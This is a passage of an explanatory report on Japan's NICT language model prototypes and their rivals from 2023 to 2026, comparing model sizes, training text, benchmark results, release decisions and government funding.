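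| NTT tsuzumi (November 2023) | 7 billion; smaller version 0.6 billion | Not stated | Adaptable to each customer | Sold to businesses from March 2024 |
| OpenAI GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 92% English, 0.2% Japanese | Some later versions | Closed; paid access |
| Meta Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7, 13 or 70 billion | Mainly English | Base and chat versions | Free to download under Meta's licence |

The prototype was large by Japanese standards. According to Fujitsu's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"*, most language models that Japanese companies developed in 2023 had fewer than 7 billion parameters. LLM-jp's *Overview of Japanese LLMs*, a volunteer-maintained list of public models, includes three 13-billion-parameter models from 2023 and no larger model that a Japanese team trained from scratch that year. NICT's model had about three times as many parameters as those three. It may not have been the largest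 in Japan, however, because the messaging company LINE had a closed model, HyperCLOVA.

Ranking the models by training text gives a different order. LLM-jp used about 23 tokens per parameter, based on the figures in NII's *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters* (2023). NICT used an estimated 1.5. The Japanese half of LLM-jp's text was 145 billion tokens, about two and a half times NICT's whole collection, though this ratio is rough because the teams used different tokenizers. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-13B, also from 2023, on 1.5 trillion tokens.

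Two days after NICT's announcement, NEC (2023) argued against relying on size, saying that performance also depends on the amount of good training data and training time. It therefore kept its model small enough to run on one GPU and used a lot of data and computing time instead. NICT's prototype needed eight GPUs. In a later paper, *NEC's LLM with Superior Japanese Language Proficiency*, NEC also credited careful instruction tuning, which NICT had skipped.

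To support its case, NEC reported that its model answered 81.1% of questions correctly on a five-option multiple-choice test of common sense, after being shown three worked examples. On a reading test, 84.3% of the model's answers matched the official ones exactly. NEC ran the tests itself, but they are standard ones that other developers can use.

The common-sense score is less impressive than NEC's description of its model's Japanese as "world-class" suggests. Passaglia (2023), in *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?*, reports that the leading open model, a discriminative model from Waseda University, had already reached 90.7% on the same test. The comparison is a little unfair to NEC, because developers normally fine-tune discriminative models for each task and NEC had not fine-tuned its own model. Still, it supports NICT's old preference for discriminative models for choosing among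 fixed answers.

NTT made an even smaller model, tsuzumi. The company wanted to reduce electricity use and the cost of serving customers, and planned to adapt the model to each industry with small add-on components instead of retraining the whole network (NTT, 2023). A hospital or call centre could reasonably prefer tsuzumi to a 40-billion-parameter base model, even if the larger model wrote somewhat better Japanese.

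### Did NICT publish the model?

NICT does not appear to have published the prototype's weights, the parameter values needed to run it. In July 2023 it invited organisations to do joint research but did not offer a download. LLM-jp's list of models includes a small BERT that NICT trained on Japanese Wikipedia and released under an open licence, but no generative model from NICT. The volunteers who compile the list warn that it may be incomplete, so it doesn't prove that NICT never released the weights. Keeping them unpublished would fit with Ohtake's doubts about open-source release and with NICT's later decision to share its trial models with Japanese companies through joint research.

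Unlike NICT, LLM-jp published its model, training text and tools. It warned that the model was at an early stage and not safe enough for practical services, so being unfinished did not in itself prevent a model's release. Withholding its model gave NICT more control over misuse, but outsiders could not check its assessment of the prototype.

Researchers who wanted to experiment with a large model could soon use Llama 2. By the end of 2023, the Swallow Project and Stability AI had both published Japanese versions of the 70-billion-parameter model. Stability AI made its version by training Llama 2 on another 100 billion tokens. Within six months of NICT's announcement, anyone could download a model adapted to Japanese and nearly twice the size of NICT's prototype. The prototype kept its size advantage only over models that Japanese teams had trained from scratch.

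### How well GPT models handled Japanese

OpenAI's models had clear handicaps in Japanese. Passaglia, a physicist at the University of Tokyo who studies Japanese language models, pointed first to the tokenizer, which turns the English word "dog" into one token but the single Japanese character with the same meaning into three. The Lord's Prayer takes 68 tokens in an English version and 142 in a Japanese one. GPT-4 was therefore about twice as slow in Japanese and, because OpenAI charges by the token, twice as expensive.

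GPT-4 was nevertheless the best language model for Japanese that Passaglia found. OpenAI had tested it on a machine-translated version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 79.9% in Japanese and 85.5% in English. Machine translation can garble questions, so translation errors may account for part of the difference.

Passaglia also tested GPT-4 on questions from the common-sense test that NEC used, which was written in Japanese. GPT-4's score came close to the human score of 98.6%, but it was an upper bound, because Passaglia gave GPT-4 only the questions that GPT-3 had got wrong and assumed it would get the others right. GPT-4 may also have seen the questions during training. It had trouble with pronunciation, which Japanese characters often do not show. One question asked for a word that sounds like the object that steadies a boat. The expected answer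 was "anger", because the Japanese words for "anger" and "anchor" are both pronounced *ikari*, but GPT-4 chose "anchor".

These results suggest that a model can produce good Japanese without being trained mostly on Japanese text. If 0.2% of GPT-3's roughly 300 billion words of training text were Japanese, it had only about 600 million Japanese words, perhaps a hundredth of what NICT used. ChatGPT still performed better than NICT's prototype. Fine-tuning explains some of the gap, and OpenAI may have added more Japanese text for GPT-3.5, but much of what a model learns from English probably also helps it in Japanese.

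Passaglia concluded that the ideal model for Japanese would be trained on a mixture of languages, because OpenAI's results suggest that a mixture improves performance in all of them. NEC and LLM-jp both used mixtures. According to NII, only about 592 billion of the 2.1 trillion tokens used to train its later 172-billion-parameter model were Japanese. NICT's decision to use only Japanese made sense for a quick prototype, but it looks like a mistake if the goal was the most capable model.

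GPT-4 did not necessarily write Japanese like a native speaker. Scientific American's *Why Japan Is Building Its Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023) describes job-application emails that might lack the standard polite phrases and read like translations from English. Passaglia and colleagues tried to measure such faults with Rakuda, a ranking based on open-ended questions about Japan. GPT-4 came first and the best open Japanese model fourth. GPT-4 was also the judge, which weakens the result, although an earlier study found that it agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time.

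### Press coverage

The Scientific American article is a reprint of a survey of Japanese language models that *Nature* published on 14 September 2023. It covers NEC, SoftBank and the team using the Fugaku supercomputer, but does not mention NICT. The omission is a little odd, because the Fugaku team was hoping for a model with at least 30 billion parameters and NICT had already trained one with 40 billion. (Fugaku-LLM ended up with 13 billion.)

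The article also overstates the case for Japanese models by wrongly claiming that ChatGPT must translate a Japanese question into English, find the answer and translate it back. As Passaglia explains, the network processes Japanese tokens in the same way as English ones.

The Japan Times (2023) reported on NEC's model three days after NICT's announcement, emphasising the model's proficiency in Japanese and NEC's sales target of 50 billion yen over three years. Neither article is about NICT's release, so neither shows how journalists received the prototype or whether they reported NICT's warnings about it.

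### Bigger prototypes

NICT was already training a 179-billion-parameter model when it announced the 40-billion-parameter one. It expected to finish in mid-July 2023 and wanted to use the run to find suitable training settings. NTT estimated that training a model of about this size takes 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than a nuclear power plant generates in an hour.

In October 2023, however, NII announced that it was starting work on a 175-billion-parameter model, and said that no other organisation in Japan had yet built or released one of that size. NICT may have been late in training its 179-billion-parameter model, or NII may not have known about the model because NICT had kept it private. By September 2024, NICT was showing text generated by the model.

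The 179-billion-parameter model's text was not obviously better than the smaller models' output. In NICT's example about coffee after meals, its answer was that caffeine activates an enzyme that breaks down fat. A 13-billion-parameter model's answer, that caffeine stimulates gastric juices and helps digestion, was closer to the question, though one example is not enough to rank the models.

By March 2025 NICT had built prototypes with 13, 40, 179, 234 and 311 billion parameters. Torisawa had the impression that the bigger ones were better at unreasonable requests. His example came from a book on innovation, which describes using gambling to help older people remember their medicine. NICT asked its models to turn this into a concrete plan, and Torisawa marked the results:

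- The 311-billion model got 120 points. It came up with almost the same plan that people in the United States had actually considered, and added a new idea based on a game like Tamagotchi, in which the player looks after a virtual pet.
- The 234-billion model got 30 points for suggesting bets on whether other people had taken their medicine.
- The 13-billion model got no points.

The result is interesting because NICT had trained the 311-billion model on the least text of the three and the 13-billion model on a relatively large amount. Size may matter more for making unusual connections than for recalling facts. But the comparison used only one request, and the person judging the replies already knew the answer from the book. Language models can also give very different replies to the same prompt. Torisawa called the result an impression, and the evidence supports little more than that. He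 also noted that developers could now make small models much cleverer through distillation, or training them on the output of a very large model.

In NICT's more systematic trials, the quality and quantity of text and the training settings often mattered in ways it had not expected, which suggests that size was not the main factor. NICT did not publish the measurements, so other developers can't tell which changes helped. The finding explains why NICT trained two small test models in early 2025 before attempting another large one, where a bad choice would waste much more computing time. The test models had 8 and 16 billion parameters and took 12 machines about 45 to 50 days, according to *ABCI 3.0開発加速利用 （2024年度）成果概要*, NICT's summary of its work on the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer in fiscal 2024.

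NICT used Llama's network design for these trials, but not its trained parameters. NICT still planned to train the next large model from scratch on Japanese text alone.

### The 208-billion-parameter model and PLaMo-3-NICT

NICT built that model, which has 208 billion parameters, between April 2025 and March 2026. NICT's *ABCI 3.0開発加速利用 （2025年度）成果概要*, the summary for the following year, gives the size of the model's training text as 12 TB. The text was in Japanese and came partly from NICT's web archive, but it also included synthetic (software-generated) text from Preferred Networks.

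At about six bytes per token, the ratio in NICT's 22.9 TB collection, 12 TB of text is roughly 2 trillion tokens, or nearly ten per parameter. That is more than six times the estimated ratio for the 2023 prototype. NICT had therefore greatly reduced the shortage of text, even while making the model five times as large. NICT describes the new model as faithful to Japanese culture and identity but has not published test results that support this. A convincing test would compare it with a multilingual model of similar size on questions about Japan and have people who built neither model judge the answers.

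NICT and Preferred Networks jointly developed versions of PLaMo-3-NICT with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters, all smaller than the 2023 prototype. Preferred Networks published them for public use on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It then used them to develop its own PLaMo 3.0 Prime, and released a beta version in March 2026.

Publishing the model was a change for NICT, since Ohtake had questioned open-source release as recently as September 2024. NICT has not explained the change, but it may have followed the practice of its partner, Preferred Networks, which had been publishing models since 2023. Outsiders can now test a model that NICT helped to make, though they can't easily separate the effect of NICT's text from that of Preferred Networks' training methods.

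NICT has also worked with the telecommunications company KDDI on reducing hallucination. Mobile World Live reported that NICT contributes data from more than 60 billion web pages and KDDI contributes techniques for controlling false output. The two also want models to handle map images and information about buildings. NICT's large collection of Japanese text is probably more useful to its partner companies than its experience of building very large networks, because they can increasingly get that expertise elsewhere.

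*Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (The Japan News, September 2025) reported that the government planned to support a domestic model based on Japanese data and technology, to avoid depending on the United States and China.

### Japanese models in late 2026

Japanese developers now have capable open models of moderate size. NII released its LLM-jp-4 models in April 2026 and tested them on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10. NII's *ABCI 3.0開発加速利用 （2025年度）成果概要* reports scores of 7.54 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.82 for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7.14 for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model similar in size to NII's smaller one.

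This is progress since 2023, when Passaglia described Japanese models as "far behind GPT-4". But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so NII had overtaken a model that was nearly two years old. LLM-jp-4's lead over Qwen3-8B also depends on the test, since the two models had about the same average score on NII's broader set of Japanese tests.

NII has since concentrated on the later stages of training. NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) ("LLM-jp-4.1 series released") announced the September 2026 release of LLM-jp-4.1, with models of about 8.6, 32 and 33 billion parameters. The new versions are better at mathematics and science, can call other programs, and are less likely to add unrequested information to their answers. NII published the tuning data as well as the models. It plans to use reinforcement learning for the next series.

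The strongest American and Chinese models remain ahead, and the Japanese government is now spending far more to catch up. In June 2026 the industry ministry announced 387.3 billion yen in aid for a model to control robots, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other firms, leads the project, with engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The aid is about 13 times the 30 billion yen that *Nature* reported in 2023 as the minimum cost of a planned Japanese model for science. Noetra's model is meant to work with more than text, and the ministry wants to make it widely available to Japanese companies.
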